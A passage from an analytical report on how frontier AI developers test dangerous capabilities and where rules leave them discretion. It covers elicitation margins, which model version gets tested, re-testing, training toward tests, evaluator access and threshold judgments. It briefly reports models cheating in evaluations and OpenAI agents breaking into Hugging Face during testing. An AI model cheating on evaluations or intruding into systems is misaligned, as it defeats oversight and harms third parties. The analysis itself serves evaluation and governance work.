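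However, the Code only requires the margin to be "appropriate". Suppose a tier begins at 50% and a model scores 35%. One developer adds 10 points for statistical error, gets 45% and stops testing. A more cautious developer notes that METR once measured a score 2.4 times Anthropic's for the same Claude model, and multiplies 35% by 2.4 to get 84%. It must then either treat the tier as reached or test further until it can justify a smaller margin. Both developers could call their margins appropriate, and the Code gives no figure that would prove either wrong.

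### Where the Code is precise

The Code is more specific about what developers must tell the Commission's AI Office. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must submit a report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it elicited the model's capabilities and scored the answers. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

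Reed and colleagues found that the biology reports of spring 2025 lacked the elicitation details and these conditions, among other things. Under the Code, this information goes to a regulator but not necessarily to the public.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to catch a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. If a scaffold drops the answer options from half the questions, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five samples will show it. If a model cheats in 5% of its attempts, that chance falls to 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a case. It can ask for more samples, but it first needs a reason to suspect something.

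The Code also requires a developer, after release, to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. None of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated had promised outside evaluators such independence. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that developers must have independent evaluators assess a model, unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies or they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

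The measures on evaluation and risk acceptance let the developer choose the test methods. They list question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, trials with human participants and several other methods as examples, but do not specify a task set or a score that determines the verdict.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and warned stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. The drafters had instead "sharpened" the commitments on reporting. In effect, they chose to make testing easier to inspect rather than uniform, and they seem to have done so knowingly.

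### What the Commission can enforce

Companies do not have to sign the Code. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, they may show in other ways that they meet the AI Act's requirements, which have applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those requirements by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

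Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could accept that a developer had followed every procedure and still find its elicitation too weak. Officials with access to the model could repeat a doubtful test with a larger budget, if they had the staff and equipment to do it well. Developers would probably learn more from one published decision on whether a particular scaffold or token limit met the standard than from the glossary.

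The powers are too new to show whether European developers' scores have moved closer to what a capable user could obtain. There is some sign that the Code has informal influence. The Future of Life Institute used the appendix on elicitation as a standard for comparing the reports of eight developers, including Chinese companies and xAI. It recorded practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts in tests on weapons. Outsiders can judge companies against the Code's wording without waiting for the Commission, but they can only compare what the companies disclose.

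### Shared methods for outside evaluators

The NAAIMES guidance gives more detail on the daily work of testing. It covers automated tests, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers, and assumes that evaluators use existing benchmarks. It recommends that evaluators decide in advance what they want to measure, run each question several times, check the automatic grader against human judgments and read transcripts for signs of cheating.

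On comparability, NAAIMES separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same across models. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure what each model can do, because a result from a prompt that works badly on one model is poor evidence of that model's ability. This handles the conflict between comparable and accurate scores well, but it leaves each evaluator to decide how hard to look for a better prompt.

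Some of the advice would directly limit the selection of favorable results. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and the reason for their final choice. From a complete log, a reader could tell whether a reported score was the only one or the lowest of five, but not whether a method nobody tried would have worked better.

For elicitation, the guidance also recommends that evaluators start by exploring the model's behavior by hand on two to five questions, then use 70% to 80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the score they report. The split prevents them from tuning a method on the same questions that measure it. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

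The split makes scores on a small test less precise. OpenAI's tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, so an evaluator who followed the rule of thumb would report a score based on only 12 to 18 of them. At OpenAI's cutoff of 80%, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 10 points to between 18 and 23. A developer with a result just under the cutoff could then much more easily call it inconclusive. A regulator that required the split would also have to require more questions.

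Outside evaluators are also advised to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's reported scores and to investigate large differences, in case a provider is serving the model in a degraded state. This check helps find technical faults, but it is little evidence of how close either score comes to the model's full capability. It could even mislead evaluators, because if both they and the developer elicited the model weakly, agreement between their scores would look like confirmation.

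The largest gaps come from the guidance's scope. It excludes the interpretation of results, including the criterion for passing. It also excludes agent tests, expert assessments, and trials that measure how much a model helps human participants. These are among the tests that matter most for hacking and biological weapons. For agents, NAAIMES refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2 and other publications on reliability, scaffolds and secure test environments.

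NAAIMES also takes three test design principles from NIST: comparability, resemblance to real use and control of costs. It uses the term "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimization". The principle on costs is realistic for small evaluators, but it sets no minimum budget for an informative test. NAAIMES leaves open whether evaluations that use less compute count as good practice.

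The UK AI Security Institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network's members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. France's institute has advised evaluators with little money to decide first which results would change the next step. A developer that stated this before testing would have supplied much of a pass criterion.

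### Government tests by invitation

According to Stanciuc, a White House official told reporters that the US cyber framework was complete by its deadline and that talks on next steps had begun. The framework follows from an executive order on promoting "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Institute for Security and Technology), which President Trump signed at the beginning of June 2026. The framework's tests are meant to measure a model's offensive abilities before its wider release, but developers are free to decline them.

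The metrics were still undisclosed at completion. Keeping a test secret prevents developers from tuning a model to its questions and attackers from learning from it. But a secret pass criterion can't work as a common floor for developers' own assessments, because a company can't meet a minimum it doesn't know. The government could solve that problem by sharing the metrics privately with every participating developer, but the public still couldn't check the results.

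The US center at NIST also tests models through voluntary arrangements. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft as participants. The center's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), uses different methods. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI test their models but repeated their objections to the lack of standardization between the two institutes. AISI's findings do not bind the companies.

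A rule about elicitation helps an institute only if it can get the model, and voluntary arrangements do little to guarantee that. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and AISI's director wrote that no organization outside the United States had received it. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

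AISI's access has since improved. On October 12 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him warning that a country that relies on other people's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

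On the same day, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models. AISI has no power to mandate these practices. The new legal duties that Narayan announced are separate from this guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents. Incident reports could show that an assessment had missed something, but only after a model had caused harm or come close to it.

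### Laws that leave the method to developers

SB 53 takes the "trust but verify" approach instead of setting a floor. Ziosi and colleagues, who defend that approach, say SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in newer New York and Illinois laws. California still has to decide how detailed a company's safety framework must be. A one-page promise to elicit capabilities "appropriately" and a fifty-page protocol with budgets for each test would give verifiers very different things to check.

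The report appeared in November 2026, about a year after SB 53 became law, and is mainly a guide to putting the law into practice. It says California still has work to do, including making sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. As more states copy the approach, developers may face similar duties to explain their methods without any state saying which methods are good enough.

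Under such a law, developers would probably do roughly what they do already. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers pick "the most appropriate method" for each model, and that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety "may be equally valid". A quick comparison with an older model and a long laboratory trial with novices can both meet that description.

The Forum names specific task sets, which the measures in the European Code do not. These include LAB-Bench and a set of proxy questions on weapons of mass destruction for biology, and SWE-bench for autonomous software work. The Forum presents them as common choices at the time of writing and expects new ones to replace them. That caution is justified, because Anthropic had already declared part of LAB-Bench saturated. A law that had copied the list would have required a test that one leading developer no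 longer trusted to rule out danger.

Voluntary promises have produced some common practice. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, so some of the companies that made the promise had not met even the simplest common duty, writing down a policy.

### How close the EU is to a common floor

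The EU has come closest to a common floor. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter of the Code "a minimum standard of practice", which is accurate in several ways. The underlying duties apply to every company that puts a sufficiently capable model on the European market, a developer may always do more, and a public authority can act against one that does too little. No other jurisdiction in the table combines all three features.

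The Code does not set a common method. Two developers could follow it carefully with the same model and still choose different tasks, token limits, risk tiers and safety margins. One could find the risk acceptable while the other withheld the model. The Code gives supporters who mainly want developers to try harder a good part of what they asked for, at least on paper, but it gives much less to those who want comparable results. It protects against developers choosing favorable methods only as far as the AI Office is willing and able to challenge those choices.

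The Commission could build on existing work to go further. The EU belongs to the network that wrote the guidance for outside evaluators, and companies may be able to rely on international standards that cover the requirements of the European Commission's Code. The network's current document would be a poor choice for such a standard because it leaves out agents and pass criteria. It also describes best practice, while the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. The planned guidance on agents could be more useful if it includes a rule for when to stop adding computing power, such as the "minimum informative budgets" that AISI is trying to define. The AI Office could then ask any developer that stopped earlier to explain why.

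## Choices developers keep before the test is run

Even if a regulator settled everything that the EU's Code leaves to interpretation, including the tasks, scaffold, token limit, number of attempts and pass criterion, the developer would still decide which version of its model to submit and when. It would also decide whether a changed model needs a new test, what to train the model on before testing and, in most places, which outsiders may check the result.

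### Which version to test

Frontier developers keep many versions of a model at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists checkpoints (copies saved during training), internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in the paper that AI companies undergo regular outside audits, and they warn that an auditor can correctly find the most visible system well controlled while missing a riskier one.

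Different versions of a model can score differently on the same prescribed test. An early checkpoint lacks whatever later training adds. A version with safeguards refuses some questions, as Astra did on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. A bare model lacks the tools of the finished product, which may be why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, but not o3, as High in biology.

A system can also change while its model stays the same. Developers adjust its standing instructions, filters, memory and tools, and the rules that decide which model answers which request. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A test result may be a poor guide to the product if the developer later adds a tool or loosens a filter.

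The European Commission's Code deals with part of this. Its glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "model" as generally covering all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A company that tested only a heavily safeguarded version would find that hard to defend. Developers must also test with tools and scaffolds equivalent to those in their planned products.

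The glossary does not say how close to release the tested checkpoint must be. If the threshold is 50% and the last weeks of training raise a model's score from 46% to 52%, an honest test of the earlier checkpoint places the model below the threshold even though the released version is above it. Further training that materially changes a model's capabilities is a reason to update the developer's report to the AI Office, but the developer first judges what is material.

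There is no documented case of a developer choosing a weaker checkpoint to stay below a threshold, but evaluators have encountered more mundane versions of the problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, some providers switch to compressed or weaker models without notice when their servers are overloaded, and some update a model in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. If testers don't notice the change, the scores they publish won't describe the model other people use.

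A regulator could require developers to test the final checkpoint with the fewest safeguards and the best tools, and to act on the highest score of any version in use. Someone would then have to confirm that the tested model is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build a statistical signature of the tested model from its outputs and compare it with the deployed model's. An early tool, stampr-AI, checks for changes in a deployed model through its public interface.

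### Before internal use, before release or after an update

The Code requires a full assessment at least before a developer puts a model on the market. During development, it requires only "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points. The developer defines and justifies these points, for example by elapsed time, training compute or the number of people with access. The evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standard for elicitation, so employees could use a model for months before anyone tested it to that standard. The developer may continue development or internal use only if it judges the risk acceptable, but in those months it could base that judgment on the lighter evaluations.

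Harm can happen in that period. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have tested checkpoints through an interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. A rule could instead require the full test before a model's first wide use inside the company. That would slow developers down at a stage when they change their models often, so the rule would need a sensible definition of wide use.

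The developer must give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on sale, but the full report may arrive up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim version due at release must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable, but it can omit the detailed evaluation results and the account of elicitation. Customers could therefore be using the model for about three weeks before the regulator sees the test evidence.

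After release, the Code requires a developer to reassess a model and update its report if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for safety, but it sets no numerical threshold for "materially". Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per task, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If a deliberate change to the model triggers this requirement, the developer must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version.

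Some companies have set numerical thresholds for when to reassess a model. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. A model with five times the effective compute of its predecessor would therefore have needed a new assessment at Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind. Numerical thresholds are easier to check than a term like "material", but a developer can stop just short of them, and compute is a poor measure of how much a new tool adds to a model's capabilities.

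Small updates can also add up to a large change even if each one looks minor. A model that starts at 40% and gains 4 points from each of three updates reaches 52%. The Code limits this by requiring a new report on a developer's most capable models every six months. The developer can skip the report if the model's capabilities have not changed, or if a more capable model will be on the market within a month. A stricter rule would measure every change from the last full assessment rather than from the last update.

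Brundage and colleagues propose expiring certificates that name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. A material change in any of these would suspend or downgrade the certificate until an auditor looked again. They admit that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should count. Their approach would still shift the burden to developers, because a developer that stayed silent about a change could lose its certificate, whereas today its old result remains in place.

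The Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods among the reasons to update a report, even if the model has not changed. This trigger could have a large effect if the Commission enforced it. When OpenAI published its better settings for ARC-AGI-3, its rivals arguably had a reason to reassess models they had already released. Under the Code, each rival would first decide for itself whether the improvement was material.

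### When a new model counts as an old one

The Code lightens the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. In the Future of Life Institute's text of its second appendix, a developer may use this status for a particular risk under three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous capability, apart from a negligible margin of error.
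- No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models.

A model with this status needs no independent outside evaluation before release. The developer also does not have to give outsiders free access to it afterwards or publish a summary of its report. If the status holds for every risk the developer has identified, the developer does not have to provide the six-monthly updates either. This is reasonable because a company releasing a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model would learn little from repeating the whole assessment.

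The comparison depends heavily on the benchmarks, which the developer selects. If the developer had used only the easier format of SecureBio's virology test, o3 would have counted as no more capable than o1, although it did better on the harder format. A light test that the developer has used for some time is especially likely to have such a low ceiling. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, which would rule out the easier format if someone objected in time.

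Developers may also be able to chain comparisons. A model with the lighter status still goes through the developer's own assessment, so it could arguably serve as the reference for the next model. The Code lets developers disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk. Ten steps of 2 points each would add 20 points without any outside evaluation. This is an inference from the Code's wording, and no company is known to have done it. The AI Office could also object once it had reasonable grounds to doubt a reference model. A simple remedy would be to require every comparison to use a reference model that outsiders have tested.

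If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the duties it skipped. Frontier developers often release a new model sooner than that, so the missing evaluation could arrive after most customers had switched to the newer model. The developer must justify its use of the rule in its report to the AI Office, so the regulator can see this more easily than an update that the developer never reports as material.

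### Training toward the test

A developer that knows a test can also train the model to suit it, as manufacturers tuned cars to the driving cycle used in testing. This is a problem if the training lowers the score without removing the dangerous capability, because the test then no longer measures that capability. If the training does remove it, the lower score is correct and the public is safer.

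Removing data before training can lower a model's real capability. The Code lists filtering and cleaning training data among its examples of safety measures. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as a search tool would supply it. If a product has web access, a quiz without it would therefore overstate how much filtering had improved the product's safety.

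Filtering can also be suspiciously narrow. Suppose a threat involves 1,000 skills, a test covers 100 of them, and a model has mastered 60% of both the tested and untested skills. If the developer removes only the data that teaches the tested skills and the score falls to 30%, a regulator would see the score halve, but the model's mastery of all 1,000 skills would fall only from 60% to 57%. No developer is known to have done this deliberately, but a team that uses a test to improve its filter could drift toward it unintentionally.

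Training a model to refuse leaves most of its knowledge in place. The refusals protect against misuse by ordinary users as long as they hold, but an attacker who gets around them regains the capability. Astra's refusals on the tacit-knowledge test are the clearest documented example of safety training lowering a raw score. Requiring developers to test a version without refusal training would remove most of this effect.

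Benchmark contamination, where test questions or answers leak into the training data, usually raises scores, as OpenAI suspected in one of Astra's hacking tests. Higher scores make a model look more dangerous, so a developer trying to stay below a threshold has no reason to want contamination. But it shows that a score can change without an equal change in ability. A developer with the questions could in theory train a model to fail them, though there is no documented case of this.

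The European Commission's Code prohibits signatories from training on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' post-release test runs without the evaluators' permission. It also suggests that developers keep test data out of training with canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that mark a document as test material so that a program can find and remove it. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. They recommend secure test environments in which the developer cannot see the questions.

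Two checks would separate a real reduction from a cosmetic one. An evaluator could test whether the model scores unusually low on the known questions compared with a secret set about the same threat. The evaluator could also briefly train the model further on the subject. If the skill quickly returned, the developer had mostly hidden it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would have done well on the second check.

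### Who tests and with what access

UK AISI's experience in autumn 2026 shows that an evaluator's skill matters little without access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September and gave no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The White House later asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let US authorities test new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation for that request: "Because they're American companies". ITPro reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time within a month.

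The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the UK's AI minister credited the reversal to weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including at a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland. AISI lost and regained access through decisions in Washington and San Francisco and through British diplomacy, and the reports mention no dispute about its methods.

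These events show that a common method cannot guarantee an outside check while the tester depends on permission. The Indian Express notes that Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so it has no domestic company to compel instead. The events do not show that a developer avoided AISI because it feared the result, since the government made the second request and the reason for Anthropic's first decision is unknown.

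After admitting an evaluator, the developer still influences how much the evaluator can find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access to models, technical information and time, which makes them more likely to miss dangerous capabilities. It proposes a scale of access levels because the Code calls for appropriate access without explaining what that means in practice. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. OpenAI's attack on a hardened browser took Astra 41 hours, so a five-day window would allow two such attempts one after the other.

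Outside investigators faced similar limits after the break-in at Hugging Face. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

A developer that can choose its evaluator can also choose a lenient one. In the selection model, an evaluator whose results run 10 points too low would put a dangerous model below the threshold half the time. A prescribed method reduces the differences between evaluators but doesn't eliminate them, since a hurried evaluator may miss a broken scaffold that a good one would notice. An evaluator that hopes to test the company's next model also has a reason to phrase its conclusions gently. There is no documented case of an AI developer picking an evaluator for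 a favorable result. Financial auditing has a famous case in Enron, which paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo a third-party audit of their compliance every year, but the developer hires the auditor. The Code requires outside evaluators to be financially independent of the developer and requires the developer to explain its choice of evaluator.

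Brundage and colleagues offer the most complete remedy. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts and observe waiting periods before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They would decide for themselves how to elicit capabilities, and a separate body could withdraw their accreditation for poor work. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The lowest costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. A team spends a few weeks on one system and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. The second level takes months and costs about $1 million or more. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, look for selective reporting and check that the tested model is the deployed one.

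The second level would address most of the problems with model versions and re-testing, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors. The two higher levels are meant to remove that assumption, but they are not yet feasible. The proposal also leaves open who should pay. Funding from insurers, a regulator or an industry levy would make auditors more independent, but there is little evidence about how well this works. Several of its authors belong to organizations that carry out AI assessments, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, although the stricter rules would also apply to them.

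### Which routes are cheapest and hardest to see

The routes at the top of the table are the easiest to use and the hardest to notice. Nobody has measured how easy each route is to use, so the order is a judgment based on what each would require of a developer.

| Route | Cost to the developer | How an outsider would notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating an update as too small to re-test | None, and it saves the price of a test | Hard, needs repeated checks of the deployed model | Unreviewed updates documented, use to avoid a threshold inferred |
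| Testing a weaker version | Very low, since the versions already exist | Hard without model signatures or access to internal versions | Mismatched versions documented, deliberate choice inferred |
| Leaving the full test until release | Low, with some risk of a late surprise | Hard before release, because few outsiders see internal use | The Code permits it, use to avoid a threshold inferred |
| Comparing models on an insensitive benchmark | Low | Fairly easy for the AI Office, hard for the public | One test that hid a difference documented, use under the Code inferred |
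| Training that lowers only the score | Low for refusals, high for narrow filtering | Easy for refusals if testers get a version without them, otherwise needs secret questions | Effect of refusals documented, deliberate training toward a test inferred |
| Choosing a lenient evaluator or limiting access | Moderate, through lost trust and bad publicity | Easy if a known evaluator is shut out, harder if it merely gets too little time | Limited access documented, choice for a favorable result inferred |

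A regulator that could close only two routes should probably close the first two. It could require the developer to register the exact version it tested, measure all later changes against that version, and let an auditor compare that version with the deployed model without advance notice. These steps require much less scientific agreement than a good biology test does. They would not help with a model the developer never releases, which an auditor could check only with access to the developer's internal systems.

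## Choices developers keep after the result is in

Suppose a developer tests the right version of its model by a prescribed method, and an auditor confirms this. The model scores 70% on biology tasks where experts average 50%. That score does not yet oblige the developer to do anything. Someone, usually the developer itself, must first decide that 70% means the model has reached a capability threshold, that no other evidence outweighs the score, and that the current safeguards are too weak. The developer also wrote the policy that links the score to a consequence.

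### From a score to a threshold

Most frameworks describe thresholds in words, so a developer has to interpret the score in those terms before it has any effect. The table's wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from the 2025 frameworks that METR compared, and the last three rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Threshold | Wording | What a test score leaves open |
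|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | "Meaningful" help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | How much help is meaningful |
| Google DeepMind, first level for weapons | "Uplift" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | How many people would try to cause harm, and how much they would cause |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training | How much help is significant |
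| Anthropic, novel weapons | Ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Which of the model's failures would still make the experts necessary |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | How fast progress would be without AI |

Google DeepMind's wording requires the most additional information. Suppose a trial shows that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 5% to 15%. If ten people attempt it every decade, the model adds an average of one success per decade, but if only one person does, it adds an average of one per century. Developers can't learn how many people will try by testing the model, so two companies could accept the same trial result and disagree in good faith about whether the model has reached the level.

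Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while people are still learning how to assess the risks. xAI and Magic do rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but a numerical threshold is only as reliable as the test used with it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a definition, an outsider can't show that a company has misinterpreted a score.

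Anthropic writes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that they may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It bases the second judgment on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

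This is a reasonable way to read a threshold about replacing experts. If a weapons program needs ten skills and the model lacks two of them, a high average does not make the experts unnecessary. But the argument has no score at which the verdict would change, and it carries over any mistake in the earlier verdict. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic had reasoned the same way about that model. He thought the comparison made sense, as long as the new model's lower price and higher speed didn't change the answer.

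The AI research threshold is even further from a test score. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the usual pace, also meets the threshold. If normal progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 in a year, the faster pace would be equivalent to multiplying it by about 81, or two years of progress in one. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and AI must plausibly be a substantial cause.

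In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not reach the threshold if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress without the tools would have slowed to half its usual pace and the tools double it, overall progress continues at the usual pace and the model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the trend would probably continue instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The clarification is consistent with that purpose, but it also means that a model could do extremely well on a prescribed test of research skill without reaching the threshold, because the result depends on how fast the whole field or company is progressing.

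For Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that internal measures, which only the company has, showed no sustained doubling caused by AI. It added that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days and asked whether it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary of its findings and approved the final version after Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it. The agreement was unpaid, which removes one reason for METR to please the company, but readers cannot see any changes Anthropic made.

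### When judgment overrules a test

A developer can also accept that a model beat the test and still conclude that it has not reached the capability threshold. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, describes such a case with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On one task, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, exceeding both the task's 100-fold threshold and the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. According to the post, Anthropic still judged the model to be below its autonomy threshold, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions.

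Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page the same month that ruling out the AI research threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Sixteen people are a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all of them had agreed, up to about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. They also worked for the company that a different answer would have burdened. But people who use a model for research every day see it lose track of a project or misunderstand an instruction, and those failures may never appear in a short task with a clear score. An experienced researcher's view of whether a model could replace a colleague is therefore relevant evidence, though outsiders cannot tell whether that view is sound or just convenient for the company.

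Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing safeguards but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for its next major model. When that model arrived, he objected that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and said he saw no sign of Anthropic fixing them.

The best argument for letting developers use judgment is that tests measure the real danger imperfectly, so a mechanical rule can be wrong. If a test is saturated, the rule flags every new model, including harmless ones. A rule can also clear a dangerous model, which might cause harm by a route that the test tasks miss, as Barnett and Thiergart warn. A rule that required three of OpenAI's four biology scores to exceed their thresholds, without adjusting for refusals, would have cleared GPT-6 Astra, which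 OpenAI's staff treated as High.

Judgment has led to more caution in other cases too. OpenAI's other precautionary ratings went beyond what it had conclusively shown. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold but still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Its policy would have required a similar argument only if the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had promised such reports for later frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, because it did not want to depend on its subjective judgment alone.

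In these examples, judgment added safeguards or scrutiny, but in the 427-fold case it prevented a high score from having its planned effect. A rule could let a developer's experts raise a verdict freely but require outside agreement before they lower one.

### When existing safeguards are enough

Reaching a threshold does not always change how a developer handles a model. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards for a High model are adequate, so it can approve the same safeguards for the next High model, even if that model scores much higher. Whether this decision is right depends on how well the safeguards work against the stronger model, which the capability test does not measure.

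Anthropic's policy is similar. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include programs that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and payments to people who find ways around the safeguards. Opus 5.5 reached the threshold for these weapons, as earlier models had, so the finding alone did not require anything new.

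Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it uses for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For models that reach the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, it mainly plans to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more uses. The finding on novel weapons may therefore have made little difference to what customers could do. It mattered more for Anthropic's other plans at that level, which are to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on them. Anthropic also recommends that developers of models at this level protect them against theft by well-resourced attackers, but it does not unconditionally commit to doing so itself.

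A developer can also change its safeguards after an assessment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It continued to block dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology.

Such a cut can be sensible. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests a day, of which 10 were dangerous. If the new filter blocks 150 and still catches all 10, researchers regain 850 harmless answers and the public loses no protection. If it catches only 6, 4 dangerous requests get through every day. The filter blocks 150 requests in both cases, so an outsider would need to test it with dangerous requests, or see the company's results from such tests, to tell which had happened.

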